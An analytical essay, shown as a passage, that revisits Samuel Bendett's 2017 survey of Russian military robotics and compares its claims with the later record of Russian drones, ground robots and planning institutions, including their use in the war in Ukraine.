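# Samuel Bendett's "Red Robots Rising" (2017) and Russia's unmanned military systems

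## The essay, its author and its argument

*Red Robots Rising: Behind the Rapid Development of Russian Unmanned Military Systems* is an essay by Samuel Bendett. He surveys the offices, programmes and machines with which Russia intended to bring robots into its armed forces, and considers their implications for the United States. The Strategy Bridge, an online journal on strategy and military affairs, published the essay in December 2017. A copy hosted by the American Foreign Policy Council, a research institute in Washington, is dated 11 December, but CNA's *Samuel Bendett* page and later citations of the journal give 12 December.

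At the time, Bendett was an associate research analyst in the Russia Studies Program at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) and a fellow in Russia Studies at the Council. CNA is a federally funded research centre that serves the US Department of the Navy and other defence agencies, as he explained in *Russian Military Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2020). He had previously worked at the National Defense University and for the US Congress, according to CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* page. He is a native speaker of Russian, which matters because much of his material is in Russian. He wrote for American policymakers, officers and manufacturers, and his closing paragraphs advise them. The subject has grown a good deal since. By April 2026, Russia had set itself a target of 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year, according to Bondar (2026).

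### Remote control and autonomy

A drone is an unmanned system that flies, and a ground robot is one that moves on land, whether or not it is armed. Bendett calls them "unmanned aerial vehicles" and "unmanned ground vehicles". Either can be remotely controlled or have some autonomy. Under remote control, a human operator steers the machine and fires its weapons over a radio or cable link, and loses control if the link fails. A machine is more autonomous the more it can navigate, find targets or fire without an operator's command. A drone that follows a preset route while a soldier watches through its camera has some autonomy in steering but none in shooting. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action.

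Governments still had no shared working definition of such weapons when they met at the United Nations in November 2017, in their fourth year of debate on the subject, according to CNAS's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017). Dozens of states had nonetheless endorsed some form of human control over critical combat functions, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). This principle is usually called "meaningful human control" and requires a person to keep real authority over a machine's use of force.

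Most of the machines in the essay are remote-controlled, though a reader could easily miss this. In March 2017, in The National Interest's *Get Ready, NATO*, Bendett had written that Russian designers intended almost all their ground robots for a remote operator, and that the defence establishment was not yet comfortable with machines making battlefield decisions. He reused much of that article in December but left this remark out. The Uran-9, a ten-ton remote-controlled tank with a cannon and anti-tank rockets, appears a few paragraphs before a discussion of artificial intelligence, so a reader may well assume that it fights by itself. The March article is also confusing, since it describes one vehicle as a "remote-controlled autonomous combat unit". In Military Review's *Fighting robots in future wars*, a translated Russian article, specialists complain of similarly loose language in Russia,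 where people call anything a robot, from a child's radio-controlled toy to a "smart" bomb. They ask for terms that distinguish remote control from automatic operation. The essay's clearest exceptions to remote control are underwater gliders, which Bendett says should be able to search for six to nine months without a support vessel.

Two other terms recur. A swarm is a group of unmanned systems that coordinate with one another, so nobody has to steer each one. Electronic warfare means jamming, faking or intercepting an enemy's radio, radar and satellite signals. It is an obvious weapon against remotely controlled machines because it attacks their link to the operator.

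### What the sources could show

Bendett worked from open sources: Russian media, statements by officials and company directors, arms exhibitions, and reports from Syria and eastern Ukraine. He could not consult the central planning document, the 2014 robotics programme, because it is classified, as he said in a discussion that CNAS (2020) published. Open sources are good evidence that a commission founded by a ministry or a prototype shown at an air show exists, and announcements are fair evidence of what officials want. They are much weaker evidence that a machine works, or of how many the army will buy and when.

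Bendett quotes an official statement that the Nerehta, a ground robot with a machine gun, and other combat robots exceeded existing crewed vehicles "in a number of parameters" at the Alabino testing ground outside Moscow. The statement came from Colonel Oleg Pomazuev, who ran a research department in the Russian military. According to Defense One's *Russia Says It Will Field a Robot Tank that Outperforms Humans* (2017), he did not say which crewed vehicles he meant. The quotation does not specify the parameters either. A small robot could beat a scout car on size and silhouette and still lose to it in a fight. The range given for the Forpost, then Russia's largest drone, also differs between sources. It is up to 250 miles in the essay and 187 in Breaking Defense's *Russian Robots* (2017), a report of a talk that Bendett gave two months earlier.

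Bendett reports that drones made Russian forces in Syria more effective, but this is the Russian military's assessment of itself. Reports from Syria need particular care because, according to MITRE's *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (2021), the only first-hand commentary on the war came from media under Russian or Syrian control, which were selective. Pavel Felgenhauer, an independent defence analyst in Moscow, noted in Sehmer's *Drone Special Issue* (2017) of the journal Terrorism Monitor that the Russian military regularly showed footage shot by its drones but not the drones themselves. He suspected that showing Israeli-designed aircraft over an Arab country was too sensitive.

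The evidence from Ukraine is better, even though Russia did not officially acknowledge using drones there, because much of it came from the Ukrainian side. Felgenhauer recounts that Ukrainian forces recovered a damaged Forpost in May 2015 and identified the Russian factory that had assembled it. Ukrainian commanders also told American officials that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their transmitting by radio. The then US deputy defence secretary repeated their account in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) and linked such strikes to Russia's liberal use of small drones.

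Bendett concluded from an investigation that Syrian forces had probably not used armed Russian ground robots. dfnc.ru's *American and Russian Development of Military Unmanned Ground Vehicles* credits the investigation to Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators. When Russia later claimed that the Uran-9 had seen combat in Syria, Bendett said that proud Russian outlets should have covered such tests widely, but that the tests might have taken place in secret, according to SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria*.

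### The argument

Stripped of its catalogue of machines, the essay contains roughly the following argument:

1. Until a few years before 2017, Russian companies and institutes developed military robots without a common policy.
2. The Ministry of Defence then imposed order, with a programme running to 2025, a commission under the minister and an annual conference. Russia also set up its own counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.
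3. In eastern Ukraine and Syria, Russian forces gained combat experience with small, cheap drones that did the job without the expensive systems of Western armies.
4. With faster development, testing and purchasing than before, Russia may field military robots sooner than its Western or even Asian rivals.
5. The United States must therefore prepare new concepts of operations against unmanned opponents, and keep investing in its own systems.

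Bendett emphasises the new institutions most, and calls the move from scattered projects to coordinated policy the most important aspect of the future of Russian unmanned systems. He expects Russia to move quickly because its ministry does not have to contend with "competing or inquisitive legislative bodies". A month later, in *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics* (2018), he added that the defence minister had a direct line to the president and that a very small circle often made the final decisions.

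In his advice to Washington, Bendett considers proxy wars in which American personnel support local fighters and the other side has Russian drones or robots. American troops would need ways to counter those machines without starting a wider conflict, and he sees a model in the hot lines that American and Russian officers used to keep their operations in Syria apart. He also wants the United States to review its defence posture and how fast it develops and buys technology.

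The combat record does little to support Bendett's claim about central planning, because the drone that mattered most in 2014 was older than the new offices. By Felgenhauer's account, Russia recognised its lack of usable drones during the 2008 war with Georgia, signed contracts for Israeli ones from 2010, and by 2012 was assembling the Forpost under licence from Israeli components. Russian artillery in the Donbas in August 2014 relied chiefly on Forposts to find targets. The essay does not mention the Forpost's Israeli origin, so the aircraft looks like a product of the domestic revival Bendett describes.

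The forecast of speed also has a gap. It compares Russia with other countries, but Bendett's evidence is only that Russian cycles had become faster "than in years past", and he gives no figures for how long any country takes to bring a robot into service. The advice is better supported because it requires only that cheap drones be useful to an opponent. The fighting in Ukraine was already strong evidence that they were. So was the Leer-3, a system in which small Orlan-10 drones carry jammers against mobile phone networks, which Bendett says American forces had not done before.

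### The reservations

Bendett is much more cautious than his title suggests. He says that Russia's recent successes in robotics were limited and that the country knew it. He places Russia behind the United States, Israel and "even China" in drones generally, though he says the gap was starting to close. Russia also trailed the United States and China in work on aerial swarms and on teaming piloted craft with unmanned ones. Two years earlier, Work had cited the US Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone, which were designed to operate together, as an example of such teaming. At sea, most Russian systems were still in development or testing and had seen no combat.

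Bendett also has doubts about the new institutions. Several offices have overlapping duties and could get in one another's way, and he observes that Russia has never been known for efficient government. His best example appears in his October talk but not in the essay. The Altair, a long-range drone comparable to the American Predator, was so late and so far over budget that he thought it might be "indefinitely" delayed. Breaking Defense reported that news of the company director's removal had come on the morning of the talk.

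Bendett also expected economic and budgetary limits to cut down the armed forces' long wish lists. He gives no sums in the essay, but Binning wrote in a summary of the October talk that the defence minister had announced in 2014 up to $9 billion for military robotics through 2020. Sanctions added to the difficulty because Russian industry had to replace foreign components it could no longer buy.

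Finally, Bendett says that fielding robots faster would not automatically give Russia a better, or even a more capable, force than the American one, which weakens the forecast somewhat. He also describes the Russian government as both quick to decide and prone to hinder its own work. These descriptions are in tension, but both can be true if a few people at the top decide quickly and the ministries and factories below them deliver slowly. In that case, the date a robot reaches the troops depends on the ministries and factories, and Bendett offers no way to estimate it.

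### Autumn 2017

Much of the essay began as a talk, *Key Trends and Developments in Russia's Unmanned Systems*, which Bendett gave on 5 October 2017 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Like the essay, Binning's summary of the talk covers the new offices, the long-endurance underwater vehicles, and President Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters artificial intelligence will rule the world.

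The talk had a different emphasis, though. Bendett ranked Russia behind "the Chinese, Iranians, and the Turks" in armed unmanned systems, as well as behind the United States, and Breaking Defense told its readers to worry about Russian jamming drones rather than killer robots. Other accounts of the talk gave different lists. USNI News' *Experts* listed the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, while Binning's summary listed the United States, Israel and China. The lists may cover different things, since only the first is specifically about armed systems. Still, the December essay leaves out Iran and Turkey, and so omits the comparison least flattering to Russia.

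Felgenhauer had been harsher in September, writing that Russia had no attack drones and had used its unmanned aircraft in Syria and the Donbas only for reconnaissance. He called the ministry's plan to arm the Forpost "an apparent sign of desperation" and considered the drone too light and small to match the American Predator. Bendett's essay is consistent with this, but he never says plainly that Russia lacked an armed drone; readers have to infer it from the duties he lists for Russia's unmanned aircraft.

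Other coverage that autumn was more excited. By the end of November, CNN was reporting a new "Sputnik moment" and an artificial intelligence arms race with China and Russia (Cohen, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, 2017). Bendett's view is somewhere between CNN's and Felgenhauer's. His January 2018 article has a bolder headline than the essay, but it describes the Russians as "hardly 'ten feet tall'" in their use of unmanned and autonomous systems.

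The essay was not an especially early warning. Three and a half years before, Eremenko (2014) had reported in *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future* that Moscow was interested in lethal robots and lagged behind the United States in drones. In December 2015 Work quoted the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, on the possibility of a "fully roboticized unit" that could conduct operations independently. Bendett's essay has a better claim to being early as a survey, because it covered the institutions and the air, land and sea systems in one short account in English. Two longer studies, *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* by Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) and *Russian Robotics*, came some three years later, in February 2021. A later assessment, RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, still put Russia behind the United States, Israel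 and China.

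## Central planning of military robotics and what the war changed

Much of Bendett's essay depends on whether the Ministry of Defence really did bring Russia's scattered robot projects under one policy.

### The system on paper

The planning began with a concept for the use of military robots up to 2030, which Bendett's essay does not mention. The General Staff approved it on 22 August 2014, according to *Russian Robotics*, a study of Russian military writing by Timothy Thomas of the research organisation MITRE. Its aim was to make combat missions more effective and to lose fewer soldiers, with better control links, navigation and surveillance equipment. The concept led to a narrower and quicker programme, "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025", which Bendett does describe.

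Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, headed a commission on robotics, so a dispute between services could in principle go to someone with authority over all of them. From 2016, the organisers of an annual conference, "Robotization of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation", were to work out what the forces would need over the next 10 to 20 years and justify projects on that basis. The Foundation for Advanced Studies, Russia's counterpart to DARPA, worked on unmanned systems for the military, including a ground robot for special forces. Bendett places the policy changes as a whole in 2013 and 2014 but does not date the foundation's creation.

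Bendett also does not explain how these bodies would pass work to one another. Presumably the conference would identify needs, the Foundation would try out the riskier technology, the programme would set projects and deadlines, and the commission would settle conflicts. Such a system can stop three factories from building the same vehicle and can make them all use the same radio. It is much less useful if the initial forecast is wrong. The officers who met in 2016 were planning 10 to 20 years ahead, for 2026 to 2036, but Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

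### Proposals without a doctrine

In 2017 Russia had little doctrine for robots, meaning officially adopted guidance on how to fight with them. Bendett reports plans, speeches and wish lists, but notes that the defence establishment had "yet to formulate official policy" on using artificial intelligence in battle. Officers and military scientists, though, were writing a great deal.

Thomas's *Russian Robotics* reproduces a detailed 2017 proposal from the journal *Armeyskiy Sbornik* for a robot battalion and a robot regiment. Such units could cover gaps in a defensive line, act as a reserve, block a breakthrough or help encircle an enemy. Another article in the journal that year contained a forecast that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

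P. A. Dul'nev, who often writes on the subject, worked out how robots could storm a town, the kind of fighting in which infantry losses are usually heaviest. Light ground robots and drones would first find and destroy mortars and heavy machine guns, while longer-range drones kept watch. Under artillery cover, heavy robots with tank-like armour would then advance and fire directly at the defenders. Other machines would open passages through obstacles. Medium and light robots would protect this advance, cover remote-controlled platforms carrying explosives, and finally sweep the objective.

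Dul'nev acknowledged that the reconnaissance robots could not detect underground passages or map mixed minefields in detail. The groups would also struggle to work together, because each type of robot had its own control system. He was writing three years after the ministry had approved a programme for all of them, and one would expect common controls to be among its first results. Two years earlier, he and two co-authors had complained that developers and users misunderstood each other, partly because researchers justified the need for robot units with arbitrary models that ignored the larger system the robots would join.

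These articles show what officers were thinking about, but not what the army had decided to do. Thomas found no overarching statement of where Russian robotics was heading. Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, mentioned robots in five of seven speeches to the Academy of Military Science, but gave no specific direction beyond the growing importance of drones. The robot regiment remained a plan. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) reports that a senior army officer briefed Shoigu in April 2021 on the first unit with strike robots, which was itself experimental.

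### Two assessments from 2021

Bendett helped write that CNA study, prepared for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It returns to the subject with more evidence, but it is not an independent check on his earlier work. It reports some success under the peacetime system, with Russia's drone fleet growing to more than 2,000 aircraft, about 1,500 of them with the ground forces. But Edmonds and colleagues found no clear official definitions of military autonomy. They also found that state-owned companies led work on artificial intelligence and that federal money paid for a large part of it. Some Russians feared this arrangement was discouraging initiative and risk-taking. It was unclear whether private companies were joining the military effort at all.

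Allik and colleagues, writing for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, were more impressed. They too noted that the Russians had not said precisely what degree of autonomy they wanted, but took this as a sign of a practical approach. Russian planners expected autonomy to develop gradually and at different rates for different tasks, such as moving, observing and shooting. Allik and colleagues described Russian innovation as tolerant of risk and failure, and warned against dismissing it as a "Potemkin village".

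The two reports disagree about risk, though perhaps less than it seems, because the CNA team was describing who paid for technology and the Estonian centre was describing how the military experimented with it. An army can be quite willing to try out a bad prototype and still depend on a few state companies for its prototypes. The war in Ukraine brought in designers from outside those companies.

### Molniya and the garages

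Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026) is the fullest account of what happened next. She compared Russian policy documents and official statements with more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed, in which engineers, volunteers and military developers discussed their work. She then checked the results by interviewing Ukrainian military personnel and foreign specialists on the Russian forces. The method is good at catching small changes soon after they happen. It probably favours the volunteers somewhat, since they discuss their problems on Telegram and people in secret state programmes do not.

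Her main example is Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam, plywood and commercial electronics. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed it in garage workshops, working closely with the soldiers who would use it. Reports of its use in combat appeared in May 2024. The government then paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over supervising it. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000. The Lancet, an established Russian attack drone, costs an estimated $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second Molniya model and about 400 Lancets.

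Bondar contrasts this with Kronshtadt, the company behind the Orion. Bendett had called the Orion's unveiling perhaps the most significant announcement in Russian drones. Kronshtadt was privately owned but depended on government contracts and worked closely with a state research institute. By August 2025 it had lost a strategic investor, its subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers expected it to go bankrupt. In 2021 it had promoted its own small drone called Molniya, meant to fly in swarms directed by a larger aircraft. Bondar found no evidence that any such swarm had reached the front, while the plywood aircraft of the same name was by then flying dozens of missions a day.

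She concludes that the Russian state did best when it let others invent, waited for proof in combat, and then supplied money and factories. Andrei Belousov, by then defence minister, told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly".

I would not take the contrast between the two companies as a clean experiment.

 

A long-range surveillance aircraft such as the Orion is far harder to build than a plywood drone, and no group of volunteers has produced one. Molniya received state support, but Bondar mentions hundreds of other garage projects that never did. One of Russia's most important wartime weapons also came from a state-led effort. Iran supplied Shahed attack drones and the expertise to make them, and Russia set up production at sites including Alabuga, where it developed the Geran series. As with the Israeli-designed Forpost a decade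 earlier, the state organised production well once it had a foreign design.

### Faster decisions and overlapping offices

Bendett expected the ministry to move quickly because it had no inquisitive legislature to satisfy. Some later decisions fit this expectation. Parfonov (2026) reports in *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization* that in December 2024 Belousov announced a separate branch of the forces for unmanned systems, and that the ministry had set up the branch’s headquarters by 1 March 2025.

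The earlier steps were slow. The briefing on the first strike-robot unit came more than six and a half years after the 2014 concept. After the invasion of February 2022, the ministry did not found Rubicon, a centre that combines an elite drone unit with a training school, until August 2024. Ukraine, which has a parliament, had made its drone forces a separate branch by June 2024. The comparison is imperfect because President Volodymyr Zelenskyy acted by decree in wartime, but it does not suggest a Russian advantage.

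Bondar describes causes of delay that also had little to do with legislators. In 2022 the army had irregular supplies of drones and no structured courses for their operators, and many commanders had formed their habits in earlier wars. Officers who saw the problem sometimes had to work against their own institutions. Volunteers filled part of the gap. Project Archangel, founded in 2022 by the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov, opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and taught thousands of people. The ministry later modelled Rubicon partly on such projects and absorbed experienced volunteer units into it. The ministry's freedom from parliament did not help it notice these problems, though it may well have helped it act once it had decided to.

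Bendett's other mechanism, that offices with similar duties would obstruct one another, is harder to test because ministries seldom make their disputes public. The incompatible control systems that Dul'nev described are consistent with it, but they could have purely technical causes. There is a more recent sign in civilian policy. In November 2025 Putin complained that the existing working groups on artificial intelligence lacked the "administrative resource" to get it adopted across the country, and he called for a national headquarters above the ministries. In February 2026 he also created a presidential commission, with the defence minister among its members. Adding these bodies would be unlikely to help if the problem was that there were already too many.

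The new drone branch has a similar arrangement. Parfonov reports that its headquarters plans purchases and repairs and collects requests from the troops, while a separate ministry directorate signs development contracts, buys the drones that do not need an airfield, and manages their maintenance. This is the kind of boundary Bendett had in mind, but many organisations separate users from buyers for good reasons, and there is no evidence yet that this split has delayed anything.

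Duplication among designers lets the army try several similar drones and keep the best, whereas every additional office that must approve a drone can hold it up. Bendett treats both kinds of duplication as disorder, and he welcomes the end of uncoordinated design and worries about overlapping offices. The war supports his concern about offices more than his view of design, because uncoordinated design proved quite productive once soldiers at the front could quickly tell the designers what worked.

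### Foreign parts

Bendett also expected Russian components to replace those that the 2014 sanctions had cut off. But a 2018 article that Thomas cites in *Russian Robotics* reported that up to 80 percent of the components in Russian military drones were imported. It also reported at least 600 failures under warranty in five years, attributed 80 percent of them to defects in commercial components, and listed finding Russian equivalents as a priority.

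Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign electronics recovered from Russian weapons, with more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. Bondar selected the 705 components that came from drones and could support onboard artificial intelligence: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

US companies made more than half of the chips, including about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Swiss companies made over a fifth of the processors and Dutch companies about 8 percent. Chinese companies made about 16 percent of the sensors, Japanese companies 15 percent and Dutch companies just under 14 percent. China's share of all the chips was below 9 percent, which is surprisingly low given its reputation as Russia's supplier. But these figures count chips by the maker's home country, not by the route they took. Since 2022,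 most such chips have reached Russia through China and Hong Kong.

The count shows that Russian drones still contained many foreign parts of the kind that autonomy requires, though a capable processor does not prove that a drone used artificial intelligence. The count does not measure how far Russia has replaced foreign parts in general, because the database contains only foreign components. The share of Russian parts could have doubled without changing these percentages.

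A Russian draft strategy for unmanned aviation that Bondar examined still lists replacing foreign engines, electronics, flight controllers and navigation modules as a goal, with targets for 2030 and 2035. Molniya's designers avoided the problem by choosing common civilian parts, because sanctions can hardly stop the trade in them. The forecast correctly identified Moscow's aim but, on this evidence, was too optimistic about what it would achieve by now.

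### The unmanned systems branch

In autumn 2025 Putin ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. The intelligence service expects the reform to produce around 190 battalions, most of them drone units in the ground forces, airborne forces and naval infantry. Plans for ground robots are less developed.

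Parfonov, drawing on Russian planning documents and an article in the General Staff's journal, describes a four-phase plan that would end with nearly 210,000 people. He gives two figures for battalions, 150 in the final structure and at least 204 inside brigades, regiments and bases by 2028. Both differ from the Estonian figure of 190, which is best read as a rough size because the sources may be counting different kinds of unit. The second phase needed 77.7 billion roubles, about $900 million, that the budget for 2025 and 2026 did not contain. Even so, Parfonov reports that some units were forming ahead of schedule.

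This is central planning on a far larger scale than anything in the essay, but the order of events suggests that it does not prove Bendett right. Volunteers and front-line units built up the drone force first, Rubicon gathered some of the best of them in 2024, and the branch came after that. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges that the branch's purpose is almost certainly to centralise command, consolidate the many improvised wartime units and give them standard tactics. The service attributes the decision to the lessons of Ukraine, and neither it nor Parfonov connects the branch with the 2014 programme.

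Central organization is still valuable, because volunteers cannot pay for 190 battalions, write a common manual or decide which army gets the next thousand aircraft. But standard equipment and tactics may shut out the workshops that supplied the ideas. In at least one attempt to prevent this, Project Archangel and the arms maker Kalashnikov agreed in August 2025 to evaluate drones from independent developers and choose some for mass production, as Bondar reports. If small workshops can still get new designs to the front within months once the branch is complete, the planners will have achieved something that the 2014 system did not.

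## The machines the essay listed and how they performed

Bendett names about 25 machines, often without distinguishing those that soldiers were using from those that existed only as prototypes. Sorting them by their status in 2017 makes the Russian effort look much smaller.

### What existed in 2017

In the air, Russian forces had plenty of small reconnaissance drones. The Granat, Zala, Eleron-3 and Zastava worked at short range, while the Orlan-10 and Forpost flew farther. The Leer-3 jamming system was also in use, and the Orion had only just appeared at the 2017 MAKS air show. The essay also counts the Soviet-designed Pchela among the fleet's typical drones, but according to Luzin (2023), in *Russian Military Drones*, it was in service mostly on paper and had been almost useless in Chechnya. He also identifies the Zastava as an Israeli design that Russia built under licence, like the Forpost.

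The ground robots used in a war zone were unarmed. In Syria, Russian engineers used the Uran-6, a mine-clearing machine based on a Croatian model, and two small reconnaissance robots, the Scarab and the Sphere. The army was testing the Platforma-M in exercises. The heavier armed robots were further from service. The ministry was still evaluating the Vikhr, a robot built on the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle and until recently called Udar. Officials promised to buy the Nerekhta (Bendett's "Nerehta"). Kalashnikov's Soratnik was to serve as a test platform, and the Uran-9 was a widely photographed prototype. The humanoid FEDOR was shown with a gun in each hand but was meant mainly for civilian work, such as on space stations.

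The robots the Russian navy had in service were largely foreign. It used British Tiger and Icelandic Gavia submersibles and imported Inspector MK2 surface craft. Russian firms were about to deliver replacements for the submersibles, and long-endurance gliders were to follow "soon". A drone that would imitate submarines was still being designed. In 2016, American intelligence had reportedly detected a test of Kanyon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

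The essay gives the Forpost a range of 250 miles (about 400 kilometres). The unit is probably a slip, since the ranges of the Orlan-10 (120) and the Orion (250) are in kilometres. Bendett's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military* (2019) lists 250 kilometres for both the Forpost and the Orion. At 250 kilometres, the Forpost was still the longest-ranged drone in Russian service, but it reached about twice as far as the Orlan-10 rather than more than three times as far.

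These figures do not measure how far an aircraft can fly before it runs out of fuel. The Public's *A Ukrainian interceptor drone has destroyed a Russian Orion drone* gives the Orion a combat range of 250 kilometres and a flight time of up to 30 hours, long enough for even a slow aircraft to cover thousands of kilometres. The 250-kilometre figure most likely reflects the range of its control link.

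Most of what is known about the later fate of these machines comes from three surveys. Luzin gives production estimates and losses for drones up to September 2023. Bendett's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* follows the ground robots to May 2024. StateWatch, a Kyiv research centre, catalogues Russian ground robots in *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України* (2026), drawing mainly on Russian media, social networks and company registers. These surveys miss whatever the Russian military kept hidden, so "no recorded use" in the table does not mean that a machine was never used.

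| System | Status in 2017, according to Bendett | The later record |
|---|---|---|
| Orlan-10 | In wide use; range up to 120 km | Output of 200–300 a year in 2023; 183 confirmed losses by September 2023, including modified versions; still in use in 2025 |
| Forpost | In use; Russia's largest drone; range "up to 250 miles" | Range corrected to 250 km; armed version shown in 2021; six confirmed losses by September 2023 |
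| Orion | Just unveiled; range up to 250 km | Trial service from 2019; output below ten a year in 2023; six confirmed losses by September 2023; now carries missiles |
| Leer-3 | In use, reportedly in Ukraine and Syria | Orlan-10s still served as jammers after the 2022 invasion; the loss count does not separate them |
| Uran-6 | Clearing mines in Syria | With engineer units since 2020; cleared mines in Mariupol and Kursk region |
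| Uran-9 | Prototype for future combat | Failed its trial in Syria; StateWatch finds no use in Ukraine |
| Vikhr (formerly Udar) | Under evaluation | Not in Ukraine by May 2024; present status not established |
| Nerekhta | Tested; purchases promised | Still a research platform in 2026; no recorded combat use against Ukraine |
| Soratnik | Test platform | Reported trial in Syria; production unconfirmed in early 2025 |
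| Kanyon (now Poseidon) | Reportedly tested in 2016 | Bendett described it in 2019 as nuclear-powered as well as nuclear-armed |

The drones already flying in 2017 and the mine-clearer later proved important, but the armed ground robots, which had attracted most of the publicity, did not.

### Drones that find targets

Bendett was most impressed by cheap drones that found targets for artillery. The drone's crew locates a target, passes its position to a battery and watches where the shells land so the gunners can correct their aim. Russian forces worked this way in eastern Ukraine. In Syria, their drones flew at least 23,000 sorties and 140,000 hours, by the ministry's count. Bendett wrote in 2019 that crewed aircraft and artillery hit most of the targets there.

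Syria was also a small test. Luzin puts the permanent Russian drone force there at no more than 70 aircraft, and after February 2022 the army had to do the same work along a huge front. The method was sound, but the army had not organised it for a large war. Russian officers recognised that Ukraine passed information from drones to guns much faster than they could. Russia had made connecting its drone and artillery units a priority throughout the 2010s, but they still often communicated badly. Smaller units came to rely on Chinese consumer drones.

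The fleet also included larger, more expensive aircraft. When Ukrainian forces shot down a Forpost in May 2022, Charter 97 reported an estimate of $7 million for the aircraft, far more than the price of the plywood drones that later flew in large numbers.

Luzin cites 300 losses of Russian reconnaissance and combat drones that the open-source group Oryx had confirmed from photographs or video by 13 September 2023. These include 183 Orlan-10s, which is a minimum because many drones crash where nobody films them. He concludes that Russia had lost most of its tactical reconnaissance drones, but the confirmed losses fall well short of that. Russia had at least 2,000 drones before the invasion, and the Orlan-10 made up nearly half of the fleet in 2019. The Ukrainian general staff's figure of 4,650 is much higher, but it includes many hundreds of Iranian-designed attack drones, so it doesn't show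 whether he is right.

The Orlan-10 remained in service but became harder to use. Ukraine began to hunt reconnaissance drones with small interceptor drones, and Militarnyi's *The Battle for the “Small Sky”* reports that numerous shootdowns in the summer of 2024 badly hampered Russian artillery and aviation. If so, this is good evidence for Bendett's point, because the artillery became less effective when it lost its spotter drones. Crews now fly such drones higher and for shorter periods over Ukrainian-held territory, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s strike drones now fly with escorts*.

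In 2025, one Russian army operating towards Kupiansk still assigned Orlan-10s to reconnaissance up to 35 kilometres beyond the front line, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces have also used Orlan variants to carry smaller drones towards their targets since at least August 2025.

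Bendett did not foresee how often drones would replace artillery shells. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches through its camera and flies it into the target. In the summer of 2025, another Russian army's scheme allotted 560 attack drones a day, most of them FPV quadcopters, to a force hunting supply vehicles 5 to 10 kilometres beyond the front. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges that Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in using drones that year but did not achieve a decisive breakthrough. Luzin had expected Russian reconnaissance and targeting to stagnate or decline, which now looks too pessimistic.

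### The Leer-3

Bendett was also struck by the use of Orlan-10s in the Leer-3 system, which jams mobile phone networks from two or three of the drones. An airborne jammer can operate closer to the phones and masts than a truck could, and hills and buildings block less of its signal. Bendett called the system a "qualitative and asymmetric advantage" and noted that Russian units were training with it across the military districts.

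Russia kept the capability after 2022. In May 2022, the Ukrainian military described the Orlan-10 as a possible "interference asset" as well as a spotter (Ukrinform, *Ukraine forces shoot down ten Russian drones May 1*), and Luzin still listed the Leer-3 among the Orlan's uses in 2023. Neither account measures how much communication the system disrupted, so they do not show whether the advantage lasted. Interceptors that can reach an Orlan-10 used for spotting can also reach one used for jamming.

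Jamming has become more important, and drones are a major target. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported in May 2026 that Russian troops were widely placing ground robots with jammers in front of their positions. He said the antennas faced backwards to disable Ukrainian drones that had flown past.

### Underwater

By 2019, Bendett had counted at least 17 naval designs in development. He named one underwater drone, the Galtel, that had mapped and monitored the sea floor in Syria. He also warned that some delays were inevitable.

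The essay gives two sentences to Kanyon, a nuclear-armed drone, between a submarine decoy and a surface patrol craft. Most of the other machines were supposed to keep people out of danger or show commanders more of the battlefield, but Kanyon is more likely to serve deterrence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that such weapons will appeal more to a state that fears losing its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An ordinary ground robot that loses its radio link merely stops working, but they warn that an uncrewed nuclear delivery craft that was hacked or slipped out of control could cause an escalation that no government had chosen.

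Bendett paid little attention to unmanned attack boats, and the only surface craft he names is an imported vessel for protection and mine warfare. By 2026 the Russian navy was forming units of unmanned attack boats in all its fleets, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 was the most prominent robot in the essay, and its failure is the best documented. Its designers meant it to work in teams of three or four, with an operator up to 6 kilometres away, or 3 kilometres for a single robot. In 2018 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, confirmed that the military had tested it in Syria.

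A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* and Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, give matching accounts of his report:

- Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle only at 300 to 500 metres. Against the designed 3 kilometres, this is a loss of 83 to 90 percent.
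- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
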